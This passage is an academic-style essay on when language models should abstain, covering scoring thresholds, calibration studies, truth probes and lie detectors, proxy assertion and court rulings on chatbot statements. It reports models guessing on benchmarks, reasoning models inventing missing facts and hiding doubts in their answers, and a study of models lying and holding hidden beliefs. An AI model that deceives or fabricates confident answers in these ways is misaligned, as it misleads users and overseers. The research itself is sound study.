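The usual substitute for knowledge is a high enough probability of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and scoring it so that this is the best policy. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs a penalty L. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns on average

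p − (1 − p) · L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above 0, which means that p must be greater than L / (1 + L). To make this threshold equal to t, the examiner sets

L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is therefore 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Research on machines that may decline to answer is much older than language models. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) cites a 1957 paper on character recognition by C. K. Chow, after whom the reject rule is now named.

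The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than inventing the capacity of a lift. Suppose a correct answer saves the traveller in the wheelchair two minutes of looking for staff, while a false "yes" delays her by 18 minutes. The harm is nine times the benefit, so the system should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. For a passenger with a light suitcase who would lose only one minute, the threshold would be one third. The information point may be unable to distinguish between the two, so the railway would probably have to choose one threshold for both.

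The rule works only if the system's confidence is accurate. Suppose the railway sets t at 0.75, so that a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the system is 80% confident about a question. The expected score is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2

so the system answers. But if the question is of an unfamiliar kind on which the system is right only 60% of the time, the true expected score is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

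Over 1,000 such questions, the system would lose 600 points, when it could have scored 0 by abstaining. It followed the rule every time, but its answers lacked warrant by the railway's own standard. Williamson's excuse for the clerk doesn't easily apply to the system. The clerk's panel failed once, whereas the system's confidence is regularly wrong for this kind of question, and the railway could have found that out by testing it.

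Accurate confidence may not be enough either. Suppose the station's lifts work 95% of the time and the language model has learned this, but has no information about today. If it answers "Yes, the lift is working" with 95% confidence, it will be right 95% of the time, so the threshold rule allows the answer even with a 90% threshold. But like the recording, the model would give the same answer on a day when the lift was broken. The knowledge norm forbids this flat "yes", as it forbids saying that a lottery ticket did not win when the speaker knows only the odds.

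A better reply would be that the lifts usually work but the system can't see whether this one is working now. This is still useful, and the system has grounds for all of it. Kalai and colleagues accept in the 2025 paper that besides being right, being wrong or saying "I don't know", a speaker can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question.

### Why language models guess

Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

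Their explanation starts with pre-training. They prove that a model can learn to produce falsehoods even if every statement in its training data is true. The proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. In the recognition task, half of the examples are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can do this task after a fashion, by accepting a text if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The result is

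err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own outputs that are errors, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of examples that it misclassifies in the recognition task. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which ordinary pre-training tends to keep small. If a birthday is absent from the training data, the model has no basis for preferring one date over another, so its classifications are right only about half the time. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V| / |E| is tiny. The bound is therefore close to 1, which means that if the model names a date, it will almost always be wrong.

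The training data also give a rough estimate of how common such gaps are, because if many facts appear exactly once, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model with only pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Calibration doesn't prevent these errors. A perfectly calibrated model might give each date a probability of 1 in 365, but if it then picks a date, it is still guessing. To avoid the error, the system has to act on the low probability, for example by withholding the date.

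A system that never guesses is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It answers the questions in its database, does well-formed sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This scripted system avoids false answers by staying within a narrow domain. Kamath and colleagues note that older language programs also had a natural ability to abstain. SHRDLU, from 1972, recognised statements that it could not parse or found ambiguous. QUALM, from 1977, answered questions about stories by building a chain of reasoning, and abstained if it could not find a chain that supported an answer.

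The restriction that Freiman and Miller describe therefore had an advantage, because some programs stopped when a necessary rule or fact was missing. MYCIN's advice on cholera shows that they did not always stop when they should have, but a language model has no comparable point at which it must stop, because it can always produce a next word.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because developers could train a model after pre-training to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame hallucinations on how developers test their models. Under ordinary scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so even a wild guess is better than abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at best.

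Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy because a few of its extra guesses are right. A developer who considered only accuracy would choose the model that misleads users more. This clearly shows that the tests reward guessing, but not how much they affect what developers build, since OpenAI still released the model that abstains.

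### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

When a system can abstain, its rule for doing so depends on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Kamath and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a BERT model that finds the answer to a question in a passage of text, trained on a collection called SQuAD. The model correctly answered 81% of new SQuAD questions, but only 18% to 48% of the questions in five other collections, which included trivia and questions about news articles.

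They first used the probability the model assigned to its best answer as its confidence. When this was 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time for familiar questions and 45% of the time for unfamiliar ones. Suppose the threshold is 50%, so that a wrong answer loses 1 point. At this level of confidence, the system would answer both kinds of question, and would on average gain 0.6 points for each familiar one and lose 0.1 for each unfamiliar one.

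The model answered many unfamiliar questions correctly, so refusing them all would be wasteful. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a second program, a calibrator, to predict whether the model's answer was right. It used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on familiar questions mixed with questions from one unfamiliar collection, then tested the whole system on an equal mix of familiar questions and questions from a different unfamiliar collection. Developers of real systems are in a similar position, because they can collect some unfamiliar questions but not the ones users will ask in the future.

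The system could answer 56% of the questions with the calibrator while keeping 80% of its answers correct, compared with 48% using the model's own probabilities. A perfect judge of the same model's answers would have let it answer 75%, so the calibrator closed less than a third of the gap. The calibrator helped most when the unfamiliar questions it had trained on resembled those in the test. Training it on any other collection didn't help much with HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

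Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, obtained better results from larger models at Anthropic. When the models could see lettered answers to a multiple-choice question, the probabilities they gave to the options were quite close to how often those options were right, and this calibration improved with model size. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse. Choosing that option is the closest a model can come, in a multiple-choice test, to recognising that none of the available answers will do.

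For open questions, they trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the target for P(IK) was two-thirds. They then tested these estimates on other tasks. The table gives results for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters. Separation is the chance that the model gives a higher P(IK) to a question it usually gets right than to one it doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score here is the average squared error, so lower is better, and a model that always estimated 50% would score 0.25.

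| Task | Separation, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Separation, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing short programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

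The model trained only on trivia could rank arithmetic questions very well. But on story completion, its estimates were much worse than always estimating 50%, because almost all of them were low. Ranking is useful if a developer can adjust the threshold for each kind of question, but a developer who uses a single threshold for all questions needs accurate estimates.

These models were mostly underconfident on unfamiliar tasks, whereas the BERT model was overconfident. Underconfidence can also make a system abstain when it should answer. With a threshold of 75%, a system that is 60% confident but right 80% of the time will abstain, giving up an average of 0.2 points per question. A developer can't fix this by raising every estimate, because the errors don't always run the same way. On school mathematics, the model trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the one trained on four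 tasks was overconfident. A developer who hasn't tested a system on an unfamiliar kind of question therefore won't know whether it will be overconfident or underconfident.

More recent models have followed a stated threshold to some extent. In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. This means that, of the questions it chose to answer, each model got fewer than 75% right at the first threshold and fewer than 90% at the second. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, the companies have since released stronger models, and Kalai and colleagues did not tune the settings. Still, the models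 were overconfident even when told the exact threshold.

Scores improved when the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. This check would probably catch guesses like the three birthdays, which differ each time. It is less suited to the question about the lift. If the model has a strong tendency to answer "yes" when asked whether equipment is working, it will probably do so both times and therefore not abstain.

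### Questions without enough information

The traveller's question about the lift differs from those in most of these tests because its answer is nowhere in the timetable or the training data, whereas a SimpleQA question has an answer that the model may have failed to learn. Kamath and colleagues found that their methods were poor at recognising questions that the passage did not answer, which look just like answerable ones. On a collection that included such questions, the model's own probabilities scored 53.1% and the calibrator 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response.

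*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that don't deserve a definite answer. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others concern recent events or personal opinion. In the group most like the lift question, the context lacks a necessary detail. For example, someone asks how much of a drug to give their dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers made more questions of this kind by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

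A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out what was missing or answered only in part, so a model did not have to refuse outright. The models did very well on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing details. Making a model larger had almost no effect. Meta's Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

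Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of such training. When the researchers let one of the reasoning models reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then solved the problem correctly with it. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer.

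The likely reason is that this training rewards a model for correct answers, so it uses problems that have one. From thousands of such problems, a model may learn that every question can be solved with enough effort. Kirichenko and colleagues offer a hypothesis of this sort, and a comparison of successive versions of one model supports it. After pre-training, abstention on most kinds of question improved in the earlier stages of further training, then got worse when developers rewarded the model for verifiably correct answers. On questions whose context lacked a detail, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first of these stages. The researchers suspect that the training examples included few such questions.

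These results have some weaknesses. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human judges only 88% of the time. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and o1, are also old, and their successors may abstain more. The comparison between reasoning models and their ordinary versions is more informative than the absolute scores because it isolates the effect of reasoning training.

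The instructions that a company gives its model also affect whether it abstains. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a description of the situations in which the model should not answer, models abstained more often but did not become much more likely to abstain needlessly. This fits Claude Haiku 4.5's success with out-of-scope requests, since its instructions offered "out of scope" as an option. A railway could tell its model to answer questions about equipment only if the documents it receives describe that equipment's current state. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such instructions fix the underlying weakness, but the instructions may be good enough for a known gap.

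### Truth directions

If a model's words are a poor guide to whether it has grounds for them, its internal states might be a better one. In the machine that Bernard Williams imagined, such states led directly to output, but a language model's output also depends on many other things, including what its training rewarded. If some internal state still tracked the truth, engineers could read it and stop a false answer before it reached the traveller.

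Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a state in Meta's LLaMA-2 models by asking them to label simple statements true or false. To find where a model stored the relevant information, they ran it on a true statement, "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and saved its internal activity. They then ran it on a false one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced one piece of its activity at a time with the corresponding piece from the true statement. If a replacement moved the model towards "TRUE", that piece had helped to produce the answer.

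Three groups of internal states had a strong effect: those at the name of the city; those at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer; and those at the end of the statement and its full stop. A full stop has no connection with Toronto or Chicago, so Marks and Tegmark inferred that the third group summarised the whole statement, perhaps including whether it was true.

This activity is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. In the larger models, the true statements in a collection formed one cluster and the false ones another. The simplest way to find a "truth direction" is to subtract the average of the false statements from the average of the true ones:

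θ = μ_true − μ_false

A probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, can then classify a new statement by how far it lies along θ. Marks and Tegmark report that such probes also worked on statements about other subjects. Changing the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and vice versa. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows the models used the information.

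The direction might have measured how probable a statement was as text. Marks and Tegmark tested this by including negated statements, because a probable negated statement is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigned "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for the negated statements about cities and 0.85 for the ordinary ones. A direction that picks out the true statements in both collections must therefore track something other than probability.

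Marks and Tegmark recount that Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that some earlier probes also failed on statements containing the word "not". In some layers of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for their negations. The directions for statements that one number was larger than another and statements that one was smaller were opposite. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe may detect close association instead of truth. Because Paris and France are closely associated, such a probe would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the directions for "larger" and "smaller" lined up, which suggests that larger models represent something closer to truth.

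Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose simple statements that the models were very likely to understand. Their results are therefore good evidence that a language model can have an internal state that tracks truth and affects its output, but they reveal little about the statements on which a model is unreliable, which are the ones it should withhold.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that these states degrade under superficial changes in how a statement is presented, for every probing method, model family and dataset it tested. The paper concludes that a model's assessment of truthfulness is based on a statement's superficial resemblance to its training data. If so, the signal weakens on unfamiliar inputs, where it would be most useful. The fault could instead lie with the probes, since a probe fitted to one wording may miss a signal that the model represents differently for another.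 The failure of several different methods makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested whether internal signals can reveal that a model is stating the opposite of what it believes. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts induced the lies. Cooney then tested 13 models that had acquired hidden beliefs through training, and verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. The detectors that relied on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on these models. A detector that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing, but this was partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

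### Signs of missing information

Even a perfect truth probe might not help with the lift. A model that lies has information that contradicts its words, and a probe could in principle find it. The station's model has no information about whether the lift is working, so when it answers "yes", there may be no contradicting information for a probe to find. The railway needs a signal that the information is missing.

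P(IK) is a signal of this kind, and it responds to documents as well as to what the model has learned. Kadavath and colleagues asked their largest model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and its P(IK) was 18%. When they added an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although they had never trained it with articles. A system with such a signal might show low confidence about the lift when it has only a timetable. But the signal would have to stay low when the system is given irrelevant material. On mathematics problems, hints that belonged to a different problem lowered P(IK), but hints that led to a wrong answer partly misled the model.

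A low P(IK) might only mean that a question is difficult for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different texts, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that it alone got right, but only by about 6 percentage points. In these cases, P(IK) may therefore mostly reflect how hard a question is in general. Whether the lift is working is an easy question for anyone who can see it, so a measure of general difficulty would give the railway the wrong result.

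*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a more direct signal in reasoning models, whose internal states registered whether a problem was solvable. The models still failed to abstain when it wasn't. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues found doubts in models' written reasoning before confident answers. In such cases, training has not connected the model's warning signal to its answer, which is more hopeful for developers than having no signal. The paper also proposes a method to make the models abstain more.

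Without waiting for better signals, the railway could add an ordinary program that checks whether the documents contain the current state of the lifts and blocks the answer if they don't. This would restore the refusal that scripted systems had, but only for equipment the designers had thought of. If they hadn't thought of drinking fountains, the program would do nothing when a traveller asked whether one was working.

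## Who has made the assertion when nobody foresaw it

Suppose the railway adds no such program, and the station's language model tells the traveller in the wheelchair that the lift at platform 4 is working. She goes there, finds it broken and misses her train. She wants somebody to answer for the false statement. On several views of assertion, the model can't answer for it, because it has no interests or is not a person. But perhaps the railway itself told her that the lift was working, using the model as it might use a spokesman. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, in which one party, the principal, asserts something through another, the proxy. The difficulty is that nobody at the railway had considered the sentence, or even the question.

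### Speaking through a proxy

In Nickel's example, a girl goes to buy flour and chooses whole wheat. Her father is the one who must explain the choice, even though he left the details to her. Nickel divides the authorship of machine speech in a similar way. The machine supplies the content and form of a message, while its force traces back to a person or company that bears ultimate responsibility. Nickel considers it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for an assertion, and he accepts that in some cases nobody may be responsible.

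The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, describes how one person can assert something through another. In 2017, Barack Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis stated that Obama had never ordered surveillance of any US citizen. Obama made that denial through Lewis, and would have done so even if he had been asleep at the time, because he had authorised Lewis to speak for him and the audience understood the arrangement. Lewis's words committed Obama as if he had spoken them himself. If a principal knows that such a statement is false, the principal is the one who lies. The spokesman need only believe that he is saying what the principal wants him to say.

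A scripted announcement fits this pattern quite well. Travellers know that announcements are made on the railway's behalf, and the railway chose the template and the rule for filling it. Staff never considered most of the possible sentences individually, but they decided that the system should announce whatever departures were in the timetable.

Groups often act through proxies. Miguel Garcia-Godinez gives the example of a jury, which delivers its verdict through a foreperson. Ludwig argues that a group can even sincerely assert something that none of its members believes. Suppose a chess club will meet at the library on Fridays if the location is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. A third of the members reject only the first condition, another third only the second, and the rest only the third. Each condition wins a two-thirds majority, so the club announces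 that the library meets all three, although every member thinks it fails one. The club is sincere because its members are jointly committed to acting on the announcement.

The railway could therefore assert that the lift was working even if nobody there believed it. But the club's members had accepted a procedure for settling the club's position, and the railway would need to have accepted something similar that made the model's output its position.

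### When the proxy chooses the words

Some spokesmen receive general instructions and answer questions in their own words, so they say things that the principal never considered. On Ludwig's account, the principal then asserts the gist of what they say but not the details. In 2015, for example, a journalist asked the US State Department's spokeswoman, Marie Harf, how better job opportunities could defeat the Islamic State. She replied that she thought there were "a few stages", the first of which was to take its leaders and fighters off the battlefield. One could fairly report that the administration asserted that it had a plan in several stages, but it would be odd to report that it asserted something about what Harf thought.

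Ludwig links what a principal asserts to what he intends to convey, or what follows straightforwardly from it. By this test, the railway asserts that the 10.15 to York leaves from platform 4, however the language model phrases it, because the railway gave the model a timetable and wanted travellers to know what was in it. Nothing about the lift follows from the timetable, so if the railway intended to convey only the timetable, the "yes" about the lift is not its assertion.

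The principal may also disavow statements that go beyond the spokesman's authority. When Sean Spicer, a spokesman for the Trump administration, claimed in 2017 that even Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons, people did not treat the administration as committed to the claim. But a principal who knows what his spokesman said, and had a chance to disavow it, may count as endorsing it if he does nothing. So if travellers keep reporting false answers about lifts and the railway leaves the system running unchanged, the railway will find it harder to disown those answers. This doesn't help the first traveller, since endorsing a statement later doesn't mean one intended it at the time.

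Disavowal also has a different effect when the proxy is a machine. Spicer had still made the claim, and reporters could ask him to defend it. If the railway disavows the "yes" and the language model can't assert anything in its own right, nobody has asserted it.

### Commitments made in advance

*What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel, 2022) explains how a principal can be committed to a particular claim without having considered it. Suppose someone asserted before the 2020 US election that Joe Biden would tackle the pandemic if he won. Once he won, she was committed to the claim that he would tackle it, though she had never asserted this unconditionally. Similarly, a state that taxes income at 6% is committed to demanding 3,000 dollars from a person who earns 50,000, before anyone has done the sum. A tax official who writes to that person turns the state's commitment into an actual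 demand.

Green and Michel then consider machines that do the official's work. Their imaginary system Traffic I detects a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour where the limit is 80, and sends the driver a letter demanding 50 euros. They doubt that Traffic I asserts anything, because it lacks the mental representations needed to act with an objective. RobotCop, also imaginary, is a police robot that patrols a motorway, asks drivers about their circumstances and decides whether to issue a warning or a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel argue that the best explanation of this behaviour would attribute beliefs and objectives to the robot. It could then perform speech acts on behalf of the police department, as long as its utterances stayed within what they call the department's "illocutionary commitments". They claim only that such machines are technologically possible.

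This condition needs a fairly loose reading. Suppose a faulty radar leads RobotCop to accuse a driver who was keeping to the limit. The department is committed to fining drivers who speed, so on a strict reading the accusation falls outside its commitments. Green and Michel can't intend that reading, because they accept that a tax official who falsifies a bill lies on behalf of the state. The commitments must therefore cover kinds of statement, such as statements about drivers' speeds, whether or not they are true.

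It then matters which kinds of statement the railway has committed itself to. If it invites travellers to ask the screen about anything in the station, it has arguably committed itself to the screen's answers about lifts, including false ones, but it probably hasn't if it offers only departure times. So what the railway invites travellers to ask may matter more than whether anyone foresaw this particular question.

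### How far an endorsement can reach

Williams and Bayne object that typical conversations with chatbots have no clear principal, meaning a person or company on whose behalf the chatbot speaks. They draw on Freiman's observation that an algorithm generates a chatbot's replies without direct human involvement. When a phone assistant reads out a text message from someone's brother, the brother is the speaker. But when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot why bread rises, no person or company is obviously the speaker. The developer has no position on bread, and the people whose writing the model learned from have not authorised it to speak for them.

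Williams and Bayne accept that RobotCop has a clearer principal, but only because the department has adopted what they call an attitude of "blanket endorsement" towards its outputs. That is broader than Green and Michel's own condition. Williams and Bayne conclude that the proxy account covers only systems that generate text on behalf of a person or organisation. This seriously limits it as a general theory of chatbot speech, but the station's information point is such a system.

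A defender of proxy assertion could reply that a company can endorse a system's outputs without knowing what they will be. Ludwig mentions that a general power of attorney lets one person commit another to things the second person never specifically intended. A company could give a machine's outputs a similar status by announcing that it will stand behind whatever the machine produces.

The car dealer's chatbot that wrote a Python script is a good test of this reply. Suppose the chatbot had added, falsely, that the script would run on any computer, and the dealer had promised to stand behind everything the chatbot produced. The dealer would then be committed to the claim, but may not have asserted it. Someone who says that everything in an encyclopedia is true is committed to its article on beetles, but she hasn't told anyone anything about beetles. The case for saying that the dealer made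 an assertion is a little stronger, because the chatbot addressed a particular visitor in the dealer's name.

In practice, few companies would make such a promise. The dealer installed the chatbot to talk about cars, and a visitor who asks it for a program has no reason to think the answer gives the dealer's views on programming. Neither side has agreed that the chatbot speaks for the dealer on programming. The claim about the script therefore has no principal, and nobody asserted it unless the chatbot itself can make assertions.

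The designed domain therefore limits proxy assertion regardless of a system's abilities. The chatbot's remarks about Python might be meaningful, relevant and correct, but it would still lack the authority to make them on anyone else's behalf. Better training can't give it that authority, but the dealer could by advertising programming advice. The lift case is harder than the script case because a traveller may reasonably assume that a station's information point speaks for the railway about the station's lifts.

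Butlin and Viebahn raise a further objection to the proxy account, which applies even when it is clear who the principal is. As Williams and Bayne explain it, someone who reads out another person's script is at best a conduit for that person's assertion. A proxy with more freedom has to interpret the principal, and arguably makes her own assertions about what the principal believes. She therefore needs the mental capacities that assertion requires, and others can sanction her for misrepresenting the principal. If a language model is only a conduit, the proxy account does not explain sentences that the principal never supplied, while a model that interprets the principal must already have the capacities that the account was supposed to make unnecessary.

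Arora seems to accept the first option in a 2024 account of proxy assertion. According to Williams and Bayne, even talking clocks and thermometers make proxy assertions on this account. It works for devices whose makers fixed the possible messages, but it leaves out most of what a language model contributes. Ludwig would describe the second option differently, since he denies that a spokeswoman asserts anything in her own voice when she represents her principal. But she must still believe that she is conveying what the principal wants, so his description still requires a mind.

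Green and Michel's robot needs beliefs and objectives, but it doesn't need to intend that drivers recognise its intentions, as Grice's theory would require. Even if the station's model has beliefs and objectives, the railway gave it no view about the lift to interpret. A spokeswoman who answers an unexpected question, by contrast, can work from her principal's known views.

### The testimony gap

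Someone may still take responsibility for a machine's output without having intended it. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine's outputs can justify beliefs only if one or more people take responsibility for them. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for justifying it to others. Most writers on the ethics of AI agree that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. If Brandom and these writers are right, machines can't assert or testify.

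Brandom describes a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot doesn't commit itself to anything that follows from the claim, such as that the object is coloured and isn't green. A person who reports that the object is red takes on those commitments, and the listener can use the report itself as a premise. Sparrow and Flenady compare the outputs of AI systems to the parrot's squawks.

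They conclude that either a person must vouch for a machine or its outputs are "evidentially worthless". The second half of this is too strong, because a machine's output can be evidence without being testimony. In their own example, a parrot's reliable squawk is evidence of something red even if the parrot hasn't testified to anything. They also accept that someone may observe a machine over time, find it reliable and form beliefs on that basis, provided she takes responsibility for those beliefs.

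According to Sparrow and Flenady, people overlook the testimony gap because somebody, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for a machine before they use it. But it may be unfair to hold this person responsible for particular outputs if she has little ability to verify them. It is worse if others treat her as having vouched for the machine when she never agreed to, or when she couldn't have known how it reached its answers.

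Sparrow and Flenady think a community can set standards for who may vouch for a machine. Someone with a record of sound judgement who has observed the machine for a long time may qualify, even if they can't fully explain how it works. But the community may later decide it was wrong to rely on the machine, so Sparrow and Flenady hold that people can only "plaster over" the gap, never close it.

Observing a system's output justifies vouching only for more output of the same kind. An engineer who has checked thousands of the station model's answers about trains can reasonably vouch for its next one, even though nobody foresaw that sentence. Those checks don't justify vouching for the model's first answer about a lift.

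### What a speaker owes a particular hearer

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Guido Löhr argues that even when a company is responsible for what its chatbot says, the obligation that assertions and promises normally create between individuals is missing. If a friend tells you that the bank is open on Sundays, he owes it to you in particular to have good reasons, and you in particular can complain if he was wrong. A driver who causes an accident, by contrast, may have to answer to society at large.

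Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that adapts to its owner over a year or so, and whose manual warns that it will make mistakes at first. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology, because Alexa only passed on the order. But if Alexa wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, or fails to turn on the oven at six o'clock, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon, which sold her a working product that still has to learn. The owner seems to have a complaint about what Alexa told her, but nobody to properly address it to.

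Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they don't speak and that we have no language for what they do. The second option is less bleak than he suggests, since other philosophers have already described chatbot output as loose talk, pretence or proto-assertion. Broadening the notion of responsibility may also achieve little, because a chatbot can output an apology to the traveller but can't compensate her, and it loses nothing by apologising.

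His example also depends on a product that keeps learning from its owner and comes with a manual that warns her about early mistakes. The railway decides which documents its model receives and whether it may answer questions about lifts. The railway could therefore have prevented the false answer that a traveller complains about, even if none of its staff could have predicted it.

### How courts have assigned chatbot statements

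In 2013, Nickel imagined an airline whose automated system sold tickets without accounting for recent price rises. The airline might claim that the agreements were not binding because they did not reflect its intentions. About a decade later, an airline did try a similar argument. Nickel expected legal and institutional norms to help settle when a computer speaks, and on whose behalf.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The reply linked to another page on the website that ruled out applying after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument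 and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

Carelessness was enough for liability, and a company can be careless about statements it never foresaw. The tribunal therefore did not need to decide whether the chatbot followed a script or had learned from data, or to find that anyone at Air Canada had considered the sentence or intended to convey it.

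*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) arose after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and supplied a link. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, then produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with him. The journalist soon established that the accusation was false and did not publish it. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. The court also found that Walters had not shown the necessary fault or any damages he could recover.

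On 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, the Munich Regional Court treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes for search results, as Google's own statements. The claims at issue appeared in none of the sources. An ordinary list of search results directs readers to what other people have written, but a claim that appears in no source can't be attributed to any of those people, which makes it easier to attribute to Google. On a theory based on intentions, the lack of a source makes the claim harder to attribute, because nobody at Google wrote it either. The Regional Court is a court of first instance, so its judgment does not settle German law.

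The cases also suggest that a disclaimer's effect depends on what it warns about. OpenAI warned users in general terms that ChatGPT could be wrong, but the journalist had just read that it could not open his link, which gave him a specific reason to distrust the summary. Air Canada's website contained the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another.

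The same distinction matters for assertion. A notice at the station that "answers may contain errors" applies equally to answers about the 10.15 to York and answers about the lift. Newspapers still assert what they print, even though they make mistakes and print corrections. If the notice prevented every answer from being an assertion, the railway would have installed an information point that gives travellers no information. By contrast, a notice that the system has no information about lifts would withdraw the railway's authority for answers about them, and travellers would know not to rely on those answers.

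None of these decisions settles who, if anyone, made an assertion. Courts assign statements to companies for purposes such as compensating people and encouraging care, and they don't need a theory of speech acts to do so. Ludwig describes a comparable device in family law. When a couple adopts a child, authorities in some places issue a new birth certificate naming them as the birth parents. This brings the family under the existing rules for parents and children, though nobody thinks the adoptive mother gave birth. A court can likewise treat the "yes" about the lift as the railway's statement without finding that the railway, or anyone else, asserted it.

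Such rulings may still change what companies assert. Nickel expected legal decisions to affect how people understand artificial speech and how seriously they take it. If courts regularly hold companies to what their systems tell customers, a railway that installs an information point will know that it must answer for replies about the station, and travellers will expect it to. Both will then have accepted the kind of arrangement that Ludwig considers necessary for proxy assertion, so the railway could assert through its system that a lift was working even though nobody at the railway had thought of the question.
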